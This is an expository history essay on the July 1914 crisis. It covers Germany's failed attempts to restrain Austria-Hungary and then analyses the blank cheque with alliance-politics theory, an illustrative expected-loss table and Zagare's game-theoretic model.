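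Vienna left no room to discuss any of the demands, reasonable or not. It gave Serbia two days to answer, and Giesl had no authority to negotiate or to accept a partial answer. Vienna also sent the other powers a letter explaining its case. According to Пројекат Растко's *Explanatory Letter to Austria's Ultimatum to Serbia, 23 July 1914*, Vienna knew that the terms might look designed to make Serbia refuse. Tisza had wanted to avoid this impression when, on 7 July, he accepted very hard demands on condition that nobody could see their purpose.

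## How Berlin lost control, 23 to 31 July

### Serbia's reply

Pašić delivered Serbia's answer to Giesl on 25 July, a few minutes before the deadline. In a telegram in the World War I Document Archive, he told his envoys abroad that Serbia had gone as far as it could. Giesl said he would have to compare the text with his instructions. Pašić had barely returned to his ministry when he received a note from Giesl, who was not satisfied and would leave Belgrade that evening with his whole staff. Giesl had orders to leave unless Serbia accepted every demand without reservation.

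Serbia's reply to the ultimatum contained several reservations. The government agreed to publish a condemnation of hostile propaganda, though it altered the wording, and to dissolve Narodna Odbrana and guard the border better. It would dismiss officers once a judicial inquiry had proved their guilt, and it would explain its officials' hostile remarks once Vienna had shown that the officials had made them. It had not managed to arrest Ciganović. Under demand 5, Austro-Hungarian officials would have helped suppress the movement against the monarchy, but Serbia accepted only collaboration consistent with international law, criminal procedure and good neighbourly relations. It refused demand 6, arguing that letting foreign officials take part in the murder inquiry would violate the Serbian constitution. If Vienna was still dissatisfied, Serbia offered to refer the dispute to the international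 tribunal at The Hague or to the great powers.

Serbia flatly refused only the sixth demand and gave the fifth a qualified yes. Milestone Documents' *Austro-Hungarian Ultimatum to Serbia and the Serbian Reply* mistakenly lists the fifth as the only one rejected. Christopher Clark thinks the other acceptances were also worth little. In a passage quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that the Serbian authorities kept denying any involvement in the plot and chose a tone that would persuade their friends that Vienna had no grounds left for action. He has a point, because several promises depended on evidence that Vienna would have to supply and Serbian officials would judge.

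But Vienna did not try to find out how much more it could get. Rauchensteiner reports in *The First World War* that on 28 July the Serbian chargé d'affaires in Rome told the Italian foreign minister, San Giuliano, that Serbia had not given its final answer on demands 5 and 6 and that negotiations could continue. By then Austria-Hungary's declaration of war was on its way. (Rauchensteiner names the minister as Sonnino, who took office only that autumn.)

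### Russia's preparations and Germany's request to the powers

On 24 July German ambassadors asked the other great powers to leave the dispute to Austria-Hungary and Serbia, as officials in Berlin had planned. They warned that if another power interfered, alliance obligations could have incalculable consequences. This had little effect in Russia, where ministers met the same day and agreed in principle to mobilize four military districts against Austria-Hungary if necessary. The Tsar approved on 25 July, and from the 26th, before Vienna had declared war, the army began secret preparations across European Russia, including areas that faced Germany.

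Bethmann still hoped the war would stay local. On 26 July he told Wilhelm that Germany had to remain peaceful as long as Russia committed no hostile act, and he asked Grey to use his influence in St Petersburg. According to Jarausch, Bethmann also told his ambassador in Paris that Germany could not mediate between Austria-Hungary and Serbia but could probably do so between Austria-Hungary and Russia. This left Germany's promise intact, because Vienna could still do what it liked to Serbia and the other powers were to talk Russia into accepting it.

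If Russia mobilized fully, Bethmann would have very little time to negotiate, because Moltke planned to beat France first and Germany could not wait for Russia to finish mobilizing. German mobilization meant war almost at once. On 27 July Riezler recorded Bethmann's worry that France and Britain did not really believe this and might think Germany was bluffing and bluff in return. German officials had themselves assumed all month that Russia was bluffing.

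Grey's position also changed on 27 July. He had been willing to stay out of a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, but he now thought it threatened to become one between Austria-Hungary and Russia, and so a European one. In Jarausch's view this made localization impossible, because nobody was left to mediate between the two alliances. Riezler wrote of "immense commotion" in the German Foreign Office, but Bethmann did not yet ask Vienna to stop.

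### The declaration of war on 28 July

Conrad did not want to declare war until his army was ready to attack, around 12 August. Berchtold told him that the diplomatic situation would not hold that long. Germany had encouraged this view. On 25 July Szögyény reported that people in Berlin expected Vienna to declare war and begin operations immediately if Serbia refused its ultimatum, because any delay would give the other powers time to interfere.

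On 27 July Tschirschky informed Berlin that Austria-Hungary would declare war the next day, or the day after at the latest, chiefly to prevent any attempt at mediation. Berchtold similarly warned Franz Joseph that Britain, France and Russia might try again for a peaceful settlement unless a declaration of war made the situation clear. According to Mental Floss, Berlin had the news that afternoon and did not ask Vienna to wait. This is strong evidence that Bethmann was not yet trying to restrain his ally, since waiting a few days would not have harmed Austria-Hungary militarily.

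Szögyény also reported on 27 July that Jagow had advised him to ignore British offers of mediation. Jagow supposedly said that Germany would pass them on only to keep Britain friendly. The ambassador's reports were not always precise, and Bethmann and Jagow both disputed his version after the war. But Bethmann's actions that night fit the report quite well. He forwarded a British proposal to Vienna without recommending that Berchtold accept it, and explained that Germany could not refuse to mediate because it would then appear to have forced the war.

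Vienna had no envoy left in Belgrade, so on 28 July it telegraphed its declaration of war to the Serbian government by way of Romania. Russia had warned once more that it would not stand aside. Austro-Hungarian guns fired on Belgrade that night, but the army would need another two weeks before it could invade. Berlin had wanted a fait accompli, but the declaration made the war harder to stop and gave Austria-Hungary no territory to bargain with.

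### What Wilhelm wanted to tell Vienna

The German government had the Serbian reply by the evening of 27 July. Wilhelm, just back from his cruise off Norway, read it the next morning. He called it a brilliant achievement for a mere 48 hours and a great moral success for Vienna, and he thought it removed every reason for war. He added, in Rauchensteiner's translation, "Giesl could have remained in Belgrade after all."

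At ten o'clock Wilhelm wrote to Jagow that Serbia had capitulated in the most humiliating way and that negotiators could settle its few reservations. But he did not trust the Serbs to keep their promises, and he felt that the Austro-Hungarian army, mobilized for the third time in a few years, needed something to show for it. He therefore proposed that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as security until Serbia had done what it promised, much as German troops had stayed in France after 1871 until the French paid their indemnity. He wanted Jagow to congratulate Vienna and tell it that no cause for war remained. On that basis he was ready to mediate.

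This idea is known as "Halt in Belgrade". Rauchensteiner attributes it to the British, but Wilhelm wrote his letter a day before Grey suggested something similar.

Rauchensteiner offers three possible explanations for Wilhelm's change of mind. Wilhelm may have suddenly seen how large the risk was, realized for the first time that Britain might fight against him, or wanted to look peaceful to the outside world. The last is the least likely, because he gave his opinion in a note and a letter to his own officials, as he had when he wrote "Now or never!" four weeks earlier. A simpler possibility is that he had wanted to see Serbia humiliated and thought, when he read its reply, that this had happened. Berchtold and most of his colleagues also wanted a war, and Wilhelm may never have fully grasped how far his aims differed from theirs.

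### What Bethmann sent instead

Bethmann telegraphed Tschirschky at about 10:15 p.m. on 28 July, twelve hours after Wilhelm had written to Jagow. Jarausch places the telegram in the early hours of 29 July, but cites it under the 28th. By either time, Austria-Hungary had already declared war.

Bethmann began by complaining that Vienna had left Germany in the dark about its plans. Serbia had gone so far to meet the demands, he wrote, that European opinion would gradually turn against Austria-Hungary if it refused to compromise at all. The Austro-Hungarian army could not attack before 12 August, and until then the other powers would keep proposing conferences and mediation. If Germany kept rejecting these proposals, even the German people would blame it for a world war. He suggested that Vienna assure Russia again that it wanted no Serbian territory and would occupy Belgrade and certain other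 places only for a time.

Bethmann had taken the idea of occupying Belgrade from Wilhelm's letter but changed its purpose. Wilhelm wanted Austria-Hungary to hold the city until Serbia carried out the promises it had already made, whereas Bethmann wanted the occupation to force Serbia to meet all of Vienna's demands and guarantee its good behaviour. He also left out Wilhelm's opinion that there was no longer any reason for war, and his offer to mediate.

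Bethmann then told Tschirschky to avoid giving the impression that Germany wished to hold Austria-Hungary back. He explained that the aim was to find a way for Vienna to cut the lifeline of Greater Serbian propaganda without starting a world war. If a world war could not be avoided, he wanted Germany to fight it under better conditions, and for that the blame had to fall on Russia "in all circumstances".

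Bethmann gave Berchtold advice on how to handle Russia. Berchtold could not have learned from it that Wilhelm, who had promised him support on 5 July, now thought the war unnecessary. If he had received Wilhelm's letter, he would at least have had to answer a direct objection.

Bethmann's Halt in Belgrade plan also had a practical flaw. It required Austria-Hungary to seize the city quickly and negotiate before Russia could mobilize, but Conrad did not intend to take Belgrade first. Either he would have needed a new plan or Russia would have had to wait for weeks while Austria-Hungary gathered an army on Serbia's border and promised to stop at Belgrade.

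### The telegrams of 29 and 30 July

On 29 July Berlin learned that Russia was mobilizing against Austria-Hungary, though not yet against Germany. Moltke and Falkenhayn wanted to respond. Bethmann held them off, arguing that Britain would tolerate German mobilization only if Russia mobilized first, but that night they made him warn St Petersburg and Paris to stop their military preparations.

Bethmann was also becoming disgusted with Vienna. In a marginal note that Jarausch quotes, he complained that the Austrians refused to tell Germany their plans and behaved like lambs in St Petersburg, while their embassy in London boasted of handing out Serbian land to Bulgaria and Albania. He was right that their statements contradicted each other, but he had never made German support depend on an agreed aim.

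Late that evening Bethmann tried to secure British neutrality. He told Sir Edward Goschen, the British ambassador, that if Britain stayed out, Germany would take no French territory in Europe even if it won. Soon afterwards he read Lichnowsky's report of a warning from Grey that Britain could not stand aside for long if Germany and France went to war. Jagow admitted to Goschen the next morning that Bethmann would not have made the offer if the report had come a few hours earlier.

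This news changed Bethmann's tone towards Vienna. At about three in the morning on 30 July he sent Tschirschky two telegrams within minutes of each other. He passed on Lichnowsky's report and warned that Britain would fight Germany and Austria-Hungary, that Italy and Romania would probably not help them, and that Germany would bear most of the burden. He urgently recommended that Vienna accept mediation and settle for holding Belgrade or other territory as a pledge. He also objected to Vienna's refusal to talk to Russia, and said Germany would not "be drawn lightly into a world conflagration by Vienna without consideration of our proposals".

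Bethmann was describing entrapment, yet he began the same sentence by assuring Vienna that Germany was certainly ready to fulfil its obligations as an ally. He did not say that those obligations would lapse if Berchtold refused. Under Bismarck's reading of the treaty he could have said so, since Vienna had not agreed its actions with Berlin and had arguably provoked Russia. A reader in Vienna could reasonably conclude that Germany would be angry but would still fight.

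Later on 30 July Bethmann told the Prussian ministers that "we have lost control and the landslide has begun", but that he would keep trying for peace until Vienna rejected his approach. At about nine that evening he drafted his strongest case yet, arguing that if Vienna refused everything, it would prove that it wanted war at any price, and it would hardly be possible to blame Russia any longer. Tschirschky was to speak to Berchtold at once and with the greatest emphasis.

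A little over two hours later Bethmann told Tschirschky not to carry out this instruction for the time being. In his first draft of the cancellation, he cited a general staff report that military preparations in neighbouring countries, especially in the east, called for a quick decision. He then cited a new message from the British king instead. Bethmann had told Lerchenfeld, the Bavarian envoy, that he had declared "most energetically" to Vienna that evening that Germany would not follow in Austria-Hungary's wake in the Balkans. If he meant the nine o'clock telegram, he suspended that warning before it could have any effect.

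### Berchtold's answers

Berchtold never openly refused. When Tschirschky presented the proposal of 28 July, Berchtold was willing to repeat that Austria-Hungary wanted no Serbian territory. This conceded nothing, because the ministers had already decided to say it. He said he could not answer immediately on limiting the military operations, and Tschirschky was still waiting for that answer on the evening of 29 July.

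On 30 July Tschirschky read Berchtold the two telegrams of the previous night. Berchtold listened in silence and said he would report to the emperor. Berchtold agreed to resume conversations with Russia, as Bethmann had asked, but his ambassador could only explain the note to Serbia, not change it. He also said he needed to consult Tisza, who would not be in Vienna until the next day. His officials Forgách and Hoyos were more direct, telling Tschirschky that, given the mood in the army and among the people, Vienna could not restrict operations already under way.

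That afternoon Berchtold and Conrad went to see Franz Joseph. According to Conrad's memoirs, the three men decided to continue the war against Serbia and to answer the British proposal very politely without accepting its substance. They also planned to order general mobilization on 1 August, which would include the forces facing Russia.

Wilhelm himself wrote to Franz Joseph that evening but asked only for a decision on the proposals as soon as possible. Franz Joseph replied on 31 July that he could not allow Russia to rescue Serbia. He said he had made his decision confident that the German army would stand by him.

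Berchtold explained his objection to the joint ministers the same day. Even if Russia let Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade, he thought, the gain would be only for show. Russia would look like Serbia's saviour, the Serbian army would be intact, and in two or three years the monarchy would have to fight again in worse conditions. The argument was coherent for a government that had wanted since 7 July to make Serbia permanently harmless. Germany was asking Vienna to give up the purpose of the war, and Bethmann had offered nothing in return.

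### Moltke's message to Conrad

Moltke had his own reason to intervene. He needed the Austro-Hungarian army to hold back the Russians in Galicia while most German troops fought France, but Conrad was sending men against Serbia instead.

On 30 July Moltke, losing patience with the diplomats, told the Austro-Hungarian military attaché in Berlin that Vienna should mobilize against Russia immediately and reject Britain's renewed efforts to keep the peace. He said that a European war was Austria-Hungary's last chance of saving itself and that Germany would go with it unconditionally. He also urged Conrad by telegram to mobilize against Russia at once and promised that Germany would do the same.

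Moltke had no authority to promise this. Wilhelm had not ordered mobilization, and Bethmann had agreed that day only to defensive measures. But Moltke did not answer to Bethmann, because the emperor commanded the army directly. Jarausch argues that this arrangement, more than personal weakness, reduced the chancellor to one of several advisers once military questions took priority.

Conrad took the messages to Berchtold on the morning of 31 July. By Conrad's account, Berchtold asked, "Who rules: Moltke or Bethmann?" He then told those present that he had feared Germany was backing down, but now had a most reassuring statement from the responsible military authority. Around midday Franz Joseph ordered general mobilization, a day earlier than planned.

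Moltke's telegram mattered less than Jarausch suggests when he writes that it "snuffed out the last hope for moderation". Franz Joseph, Berchtold and Conrad had decided the afternoon before to continue the war, and Berchtold had avoided a clear answer for two days without Moltke's encouragement. The telegram may have brought the mobilization forward, and it certainly gave Berchtold an excuse to disregard Bethmann. That excuse would have been much weaker if Bethmann had already told him in writing that Germany would not fight.

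### Did Bethmann mean the warnings?

Mulligan writes that Bethmann and Wilhelm tried to amend the blank cheque once a general war became probable, but failed. Other historians doubt that Bethmann tried very hard, and think he mainly wanted a record he could use to blame Russia.

Bethmann let the declaration of war go ahead on 27 July, and the next day he told Tschirschky to avoid the impression that Germany was holding Vienna back. He told Wilhelm that he wanted Russia "ruthlessly" put in the wrong. His reasons were partly domestic. The Social Democrats, the largest party in parliament, had been demonstrating for peace, and Bethmann needed their backing in a war. The party's supporters were much more likely to accept a war of defence against Russia than one that Germany had helped to start. He also negotiated secretly with Albert Südekum, a moderate Social Democratic deputy, who assured him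 on 29 July that the party was planning no strikes or sabotage. Even in his last, suspended telegram on 30 July, Bethmann worried about who would look guilty.

But if Bethmann Hollweg had only wanted an alibi, he could have forwarded the British proposals politely that morning, as he had on 27 July. Instead he accused Vienna of dragging Germany into a world war, in a secret telegram he could not publish without exposing a quarrel between the allies. The timing also supports his sincerity. He changed his tone within hours of reading that Britain would probably fight, and he had always regarded a war that included Britain as unacceptable. Riezler later called the Austrians "bureaucrats gone mad, stubborn and dumb", which suggests real anger in the chancellor's circle, though he wrote this in mid-August, when the war had already gone wrong.

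Jarausch calls Halt in Belgrade a peaceful alternative or, should everything fail, an alibi. This describes Bethmann's telegram of 28 July well, because he wrote that he had both purposes in mind. It fits his two telegrams of 30 July less well, because by then he did want Vienna to stop. But he never wanted this enough to risk the alliance, and when the general staff pressed him that evening, he suspended his appeal and kept Germany's promise of support.

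### Why Germany could not take the promise back

Bethmann was asking Vienna to reverse decisions it had made in public. By 30 July Austria-Hungary had broken off relations with Serbia, mobilized about half its army, declared war and shelled the Serbian capital. In December 1912 Germany had withdrawn its support before Vienna had committed itself. This time Germany had spent three weeks pressing its ally to hurry. When Berlin finally wanted Vienna to slow down, Berchtold would have had to back down in front of his own army, Serbia and Russia.

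Vienna also had good reason to doubt that Germany wanted it to retreat. Jagow had apparently told Szögyény on 27 July to disregard mediation. Tschirschky, who now had to deliver the warnings, had been bringing Berchtold demands for action since early July. Then Moltke contradicted the chancellor. Berchtold wanted to continue the war and could choose to believe Moltke, who agreed with him, without working out which German leader was in charge.

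Bethmann's warnings might have outweighed these other signals if he had backed them with a threat. The obvious one was that Germany would not help if Russia attacked Austria-Hungary while Vienna was rejecting mediation. But making this threat would have risked losing Germany's only dependable ally, which the promise was meant to prevent. Even an explicit threat might have failed, because German officials had often told Berchtold how much Germany needed Austria-Hungary. Still, on 31 July he admitted he had worried that Germany was backing down, which suggests that a real threat would have had some effect.

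By 30 July, Berlin had hardly any time left to restrain Vienna, which received Bethmann's first serious warning only that morning. The same day, the German generals demanded a deadline for a decision on mobilization, and Bethmann set it at noon on the 31st. The Tsar agreed to general mobilization on the afternoon of the 30th, and Berlin had confirmation the following morning. Germany then proclaimed a state of imminent danger of war and sent ultimatums to St Petersburg and Paris.

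The historian L. C. F. Turner, whom Jarausch quotes, argued in 1968 that there was "a real possibility" of averting the catastrophe if Russia had not ordered mobilization on 29 July. Russia's decisions did take away days that diplomacy needed. But Franz Joseph and Berchtold resolved to continue the war before they knew of Russia's general mobilization, so extra time would have helped only if Bethmann had used it to threaten Vienna with consequences. He had made no such threat in the four days between Serbia's reply and Lichnowsky's report.

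After Russia mobilized, Germany stopped urging restraint on Austria-Hungary and asked for its military help. On the afternoon of 31 July, Wilhelm telegraphed Franz Joseph that Austria-Hungary should send its main force against Russia and not divide it by also attacking Serbia. He wrote that Serbia was now a secondary matter. Conrad had already sent a large part of his reserve south, and his railway staff told him that they could not turn the trains around without chaos. The troops had to travel on to the Serbian border before they could start for Galicia.

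## Models of a guarantee to a risk-taking ally

In the last days of July 1914 Bethmann wanted Vienna to stop, but he would not threaten to leave it to face Russia alone, because he was afraid of losing Germany's only dependable ally. Political scientists, often using 1914 as their main example, have studied why a strong state would let a weaker one lead it into war and how it could prevent this.

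### Supporting an ally and deterring an opponent

*The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Glenn Snyder, 1984) describes the choice between firm and loose support for an ally. Firm support reduces the danger of abandonment but increases the danger of entrapment, two concepts Snyder credited to Michael Mandelbaum's 1981 book on nuclear weapons. Snyder called this choice an alliance security dilemma, after John Herz's "security dilemma", in which states that arm for their own safety frighten one another and all end up less safe.

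Supporting an ally is risky partly because it can make the ally more stubborn and aggressive. Snyder compared this with appeasement, where an opponent may take a concession for weakness and demand more. A state can restrain an ally by threatening to withhold military support, much as it can deter an opponent by threatening to use force.

A weak or vague promise gives a guarantor more bargaining power over its ally, while a firm and explicit one does more to deter an opponent, so the guarantor wants its commitment to look different to each. Bismarck's reading of the treaty of 1879 gave him power over Vienna. Berlin gave up this power in July 1914, and because it hid its promise from the Russians for most of the month, it got very little deterrence in return.

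A guarantor can also try to restrain its ally without alienating it while deterring its opponent without provoking it. Snyder thought this mixture could turn out better than plain support or plain restraint, but also worse, especially in conditions like those of 1914. The guarantor's messages have to be somewhat ambiguous, so either side may misread them. On 30 July, for example, Berchtold could act on Bethmann's assurance of loyalty and ignore his advice to accept mediation. The guarantor also cannot tell the two sides very different things, because diplomatic secrets leak.

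An ally's bargaining power also depends on how much each side needs the other. According to Snyder, Germany could hold its own against Russia provided Russia had not already conquered Austria-Hungary. Germany therefore needed its ally only indirectly, while Austria-Hungary needed German protection directly. Snyder explained prewar French policy the same way. France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so it strengthened that alliance by promising more itself. With Britain, France had the stronger position and extracted a firmer commitment. On this measure, Germany should have been able to demand terms from Vienna in July 1914, yet it negotiated as if it were the weaker party.

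Part of the explanation may lie in domestic politics, which Snyder left out to keep his argument simple, treating each state as a single rational actor. That assumption does not fit Germany, where Bethmann and Moltke sent Vienna conflicting messages on 30 July, or Austria-Hungary, where the other ministers had to win Tisza over. Snyder's later *Alliance politics* develops the theory through twenty-two episodes of bargaining between allies from 1879 to 1914, many of them between Germany and Austria-Hungary.

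### Allies too important to lose

A threat to stay out of an ally's war works only if the ally believes it. Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international politics, argued in 1979 that a state could not restrain a reckless ally with this threat if the ally's defeat would also cripple the state. He thought that if Austria-Hungary marched in 1914, Germany had to follow, because Austria-Hungary's collapse would have left Germany alone in the middle of Europe.

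*Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Thomas Christensen and Jack Snyder, 1990) uses the term chain-ganging for states following a reckless ally into war, like prisoners chained together who are all dragged over a cliff when one stumbles. Waltz had described both this mistake and the opposite one, buck-passing, in which states leave others to stop a common enemy, as the European powers did with Hitler in the 1930s. He thought both were typical of a world with several great powers. But he did not explain when to expect one rather than the other, so his theory could fit either policy without explaining why states chose it.

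To fill this gap, Christensen and Snyder add leaders' beliefs about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Leaders who expect quick victories for the attacker fear that an ally will be beaten before help can reach it, so they promise unconditional support and fight from the first day. Leaders who expect a slow war that favours the defender feel able to wait while others do the fighting. Most European leaders expected quick victories in 1914. After the trench warfare of 1914–18, their successors expected stalemate. Christensen and Snyder argue that both generations were almost exactly wrong.

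German war planning shows how a belief that defences will fail can bind a guarantor to its ally. The elder Moltke, uncle of the chief of staff of 1914, had planned to defend the French border and make a limited attack on Russia to help Austria-Hungary. Under that plan, a war might have stayed in eastern Europe if France had decided not to attack the German fortifications. Alfred von Schlieffen, a later chief of staff, believed that the French would overrun those defences, so he planned to defeat France first. Christensen and Snyder point out that his plan left fewer German troops to face Russia early in a war, which made Germany more dependent on the Austro-Hungarian army.

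Other powers also tied themselves to their allies' quarrels. Russia had given France only lukewarm support in the Moroccan crisis of 1911, and afterwards French leaders feared losing Russia more than they feared a Balkan war. In late 1912, the French war minister, Alexandre Millerand, reproached a Russian attaché for Russia's weak response to Austria-Hungary's partial mobilization. Britain feared sudden defeat less because it had the Channel and the strongest fleet, and it made the most limited commitment. Christensen and Snyder see the British case as support for their argument.

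The models are also consistent with Waltz's view that the problem should be milder with only two great powers, because neither depends on its smaller allies for survival. Glenn Snyder likewise found the alliance dilemma less severe in the Cold War than before 1914.

Chain-ganging helps to explain why Bethmann never threatened to abandon Vienna at the end of July, but it explains the promise of 5 and 6 July less well. German leaders had much the same ideas about attack and defence in December 1912, yet they withdrew their support when Britain threatened to intervene. Waltz also assumes that the ally is already marching. Austria-Hungary had not marched in early July, and if a German refusal had stopped it from doing so, Germany would not have had to rescue it from Russia.

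### A guarantee in numbers

A simple example with invented numbers shows how a promise can lead to a war that the guarantor would not have chosen.

Suppose the junior ally gains 10 from a local war, whether or not the war spreads. If it attacks alone, there is a 50 per cent chance of a wider war in which it would lose 100. Its expected loss, the chance multiplied by the loss, is 50. This is more than the 10 it would gain, so it holds back.

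The guarantor then promises full support. Other powers become more cautious, and the chance of a wider war falls to 30 per cent. The guarantor would also do much of the fighting, so the junior ally would lose only 30 in a wider war. Its expected loss is now 9, less than the gain of 10, so it attacks.

The guarantor gains 5 from its ally's success but would lose 200 in a wider war.

| | Gain | Chance of a wider war | Loss in a wider war | Expected loss | Net result |
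|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior ally, alone | 10 | 50% | 100 | 50 | −40 |
| Junior ally, backed | 10 | 30% | 30 | 9 | +1 |
| Guarantor, if the backed ally attacks | 5 | 30% | 200 | 60 | −55 |

The guarantor gains from the attack only if the chance of a wider war is below 2.5 per cent, because 2.5 per cent of 200 is 5. The junior ally, once it has the promise, gains at any chance below about 33 per cent. Between these figures, the attack is good for the junior ally and bad for the guarantor, even if they agree on how likely a wider war is.

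A guarantor could easily mistake a promise that raises the risk of a wider war for successful deterrence. In a hypothetical case, the ally will attack only if it has the promise, and an attack carries a 30 per cent chance of a wider war with the promise and a 50 per cent chance without it. The promise then raises the chance of a wider war over the ally's quarrel from zero to 30 per cent. But a guarantor who assumes the ally would have attacked anyway will think the promise lowered the chance from 50 to 30 per cent.

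In this example the junior ally attacks only because the promise both deters other powers and reduces the ally's losses. If the promise deterred others but the ally still stood to lose 100, its expected loss would be 30 and it would hold back. If the promise reduced its loss to 30 but left the danger at 50 per cent, its expected loss would be 15 and it would also hold back. The guarantor could therefore support its ally safely if it made sure the ally would still suffer badly in a wider war.

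Vienna was more exposed than the junior ally in the example, because the German war plan left Austria-Hungary's army to face the first Russian attack largely alone. Vienna therefore had more reason to hope that German backing would keep Russia out altogether, as it had in 1909.

The junior ally's margin is also very small. If it received its gain only when the war stayed local, the gain would be worth 7 on average, less than the expected loss of 9, so it would not attack. The example shows only that a guarantee can have this effect, not how often it does.

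It also leaves out what an ally may lose by not using an offer of support, a point Stürgkh raised on 7 July. A junior ally that expects weaker backing next time has another reason to attack now.

### Zagare's game

The guarantor in this example loses nothing if it refuses to help. German leaders thought they could lose their alliance if they refused, and Zagare's explanation of the blank cheque centres on that fear. He uses a model from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. He and D. Marc Kilgour originally devised the model to explain the alliance negotiations of 1879.

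It has three players. The Challenger wants something from the junior ally, which Zagare calls the Protégé, and the guarantor is the Defender. They move in this order:

1. The Challenger makes a demand or leaves things as they are.
2. If there is a demand, the junior ally concedes or holds firm.
3. If the junior ally holds firm, the guarantor supports it or refuses.
4. If the guarantor gives support, the Challenger backs down or fights. If it refuses, the junior ally has to give way and then decides whether to stay in the alliance or realign, which means finding another partner.

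The guarantor cares little about the issue in dispute and would rather see its ally give way than fight. Its two worst outcomes are war and losing its ally, and Zagare leaves open which is worse. A staunch guarantor would rather fight than lose its ally, and a perfidious one has the opposite preference. If the guarantor refuses support, a loyal junior ally stays in the alliance and a disloyal one realigns. Each player knows its own type but can only estimate the other's.

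In the earlier example, supporting its ally leaves the guarantor 55 worse off on average. Suppose that refusing leaves it 15 worse off if the ally stays and 115 worse off if the ally leaves. This guarantor is staunch, because it would rather support the ally than lose it. If it thinks the chance of the ally leaving is *q*, refusing leaves it 15 + 100*q* worse off on average, so support is the better choice once *q* is above 40 per cent. A guarantor that would be only 50 worse off if the ally left is perfidious, and should refuse however likely the ally is to leave.

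An ally can therefore win support by seeming ready to leave. If the ally holds firm, the guarantor has more reason to think it could bear a refusal, because an ally that could not would be more likely to concede at once. Both types would rather concede early than later under pressure.

Zagare looks for equilibria, combinations of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. In the type he uses, players must also revise their beliefs sensibly as they see one another's moves. He finds four plausible equilibria, each under different beliefs about the two allies.

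| Equilibrium | Beliefs under which it exists | What the junior ally does | What the guarantor does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement | The guarantor is very probably perfidious | Always concedes | Never has to choose |
| Separating | There is great uncertainty about the guarantor | Holds firm if disloyal, concedes if loyal | Supports if staunch, refuses if perfidious |
| Hold Firm | The junior ally is probably disloyal and the guarantor probably staunch | Always holds firm | Supports if staunch, refuses if perfidious |
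| Bluff | The junior ally is probably loyal and the guarantor probably staunch | Holds firm if disloyal, and sometimes if loyal | Sometimes supports if staunch, refuses if perfidious |

In the Bluff equilibrium, a loyal ally holds firm because it hopes the guarantor will mistake it for a disloyal one.

Zagare has to simplify the game to apply it to July 1914. No government chose to make the opening demand, so he treats the murder of Franz Ferdinand as a random event and starts with Vienna's decision. Vienna could hold firm by acting against Serbia, or concede by letting the matter go and trying to save the monarchy through internal reform. He also removes the Challenger's last choice, since Vienna wrote its ultimatum for Serbia to reject and, in his view, gave hardly any thought to Russia. These changes leave only Vienna and Berlin to make decisions, and there is a war if Vienna holds firm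 and Berlin supports it.

Zagare then rules out two of the equilibria on historical grounds. Settlement does not fit because nearly all the leading men in Vienna wanted a hard line. Bluff requires a junior ally that is probably loyal, but Bethmann feared that without German support Austria-Hungary might defect or collapse. Either would have deprived Germany of its ally, so Zagare calls Austria-Hungary disloyal in effect. He does not choose between the remaining two, Separating and Hold Firm, because in both a staunch guarantor always supports an ally that holds firm. He concludes that a rational German government could well have given the blank cheque.

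The two remaining equilibria also suggest how the promise may have emboldened Vienna, though Zagare does not develop this idea. Before 5 July, Berchtold was very unsure of Germany, which is the condition for the Separating equilibrium, in which a loyal ally concedes. After 6 July, he had good reason to think Germany staunch, which is closer to the Hold Firm equilibrium, in which even a loyal ally stands its ground.

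### What the game leaves out

Zagare sets out to explain why Germany gave a lesser power control over an important part of its foreign policy, but the guarantor in his game can only support its ally or refuse. He finds that a staunch guarantor is certain to support its ally, and he treats this as unqualified support. Such a guarantor could still attach conditions, for example a veto over the ultimatum, but his game leaves out this option. The game therefore helps to explain why Germany stood by Austria-Hungary, but not why it let Vienna decide what action to take.

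Attaching conditions to German support would probably not have driven Austria-Hungary away. Its main rival was Russia, so it had no obvious new partner, and Berchtold asked on 10 July what Berlin thought the demands on Serbia should be. Even if Bethmann was right that an outright refusal would endanger the alliance, he could have offered conditional support, which carried much less risk.

The treatment of Russia is another weakness. In the simplified game, war follows whenever Germany supports Vienna, so a German government that gives support must prefer war to losing its ally. But most of the men around Wilhelm thought Russia would stay out. A government unwilling to fight a European war for Austria-Hungary could still have promised support because it did not expect to have to fight one. Germany's promise therefore does not prove that it was staunch in Zagare's sense.

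Zagare leaves Russia out of his model partly because the historian Samuel Williamson found that policymakers in Vienna "acted as if Russia did not exist". The minutes of 7 July show that the ministers did discuss a war with Russia but did not examine the danger thoroughly. The historian William Jannen attributes this failure to psychological stress, but Zagare doubts this because the same officials planned carefully around the harvest and Poincaré's visit. He suggests that they may have expected German support to deter Russia, as it had in 1909. If he is right, their decision depended heavily on what they thought Russia would do, and a model of that decision should include those expectations.

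In a companion article, *Explaining the 1914 War in Europe*, Zagare (2009) describes a game in which Russia does have a choice. It can respond to Austria-Hungary's declaration of war by accepting the attack on Serbia, mobilizing only against Austria-Hungary, or mobilizing against Germany as well. If it chooses the limited response, the other side can stop there or escalate. Zagare concludes that a general war broke out because both Vienna and Berlin believed Russia would back down.

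In that game, however, Austria-Hungary and Germany are a single player, so there is no guarantee between them. Zagare admits that he has to relax this assumption after 29 July, when Germany lost control of its ally. One of his games therefore includes a guarantor and a junior ally but no decision by Russia, while the other includes Russia's decision but no guarantee. The danger of a blank cheque comes from the combination of the guarantee and Russia's decision, because the junior ally chooses after receiving the guarantor's promise and the guarantor suffers the consequences of Russia's response.

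The order of moves does not quite match events either. In the first game, the junior ally commits itself before it knows whether it will have support. Vienna had worked out what it wanted, but it sent Hoyos to Berlin before its ministers decided anything. Asking first was safer for Vienna and gave Germany a better chance to set terms than the guarantor has in the game.

Zagare checks his argument against earlier crises and finds that German support varied with how much danger Berlin saw to Austria-Hungary and how likely Russia was to become involved. In the dispute over the Adriatic port in 1912, for example, Wilhelm saw no risk to Austria-Hungary's existence or even its prestige. This fits the idea that Germany supported Austria-Hungary mainly when it feared losing its ally. But a game with four equilibria and two types of each player can accommodate many outcomes, so the fit is weaker evidence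 than it looks. The best evidence for his reading is Bethmann's fear for the alliance, which historians know about independently of the game.

### Would Vienna have attacked without the promise?

Zagare argues that Vienna would probably have acted with much more restraint if Germany had refused support. In his game, only a perfidious guarantor withholds support completely, so Berchtold would have concluded from a refusal that Germany was perfidious. When the guarantor is very probably perfidious, Settlement is the only equilibrium, and the junior ally concedes whether it is loyal or disloyal.

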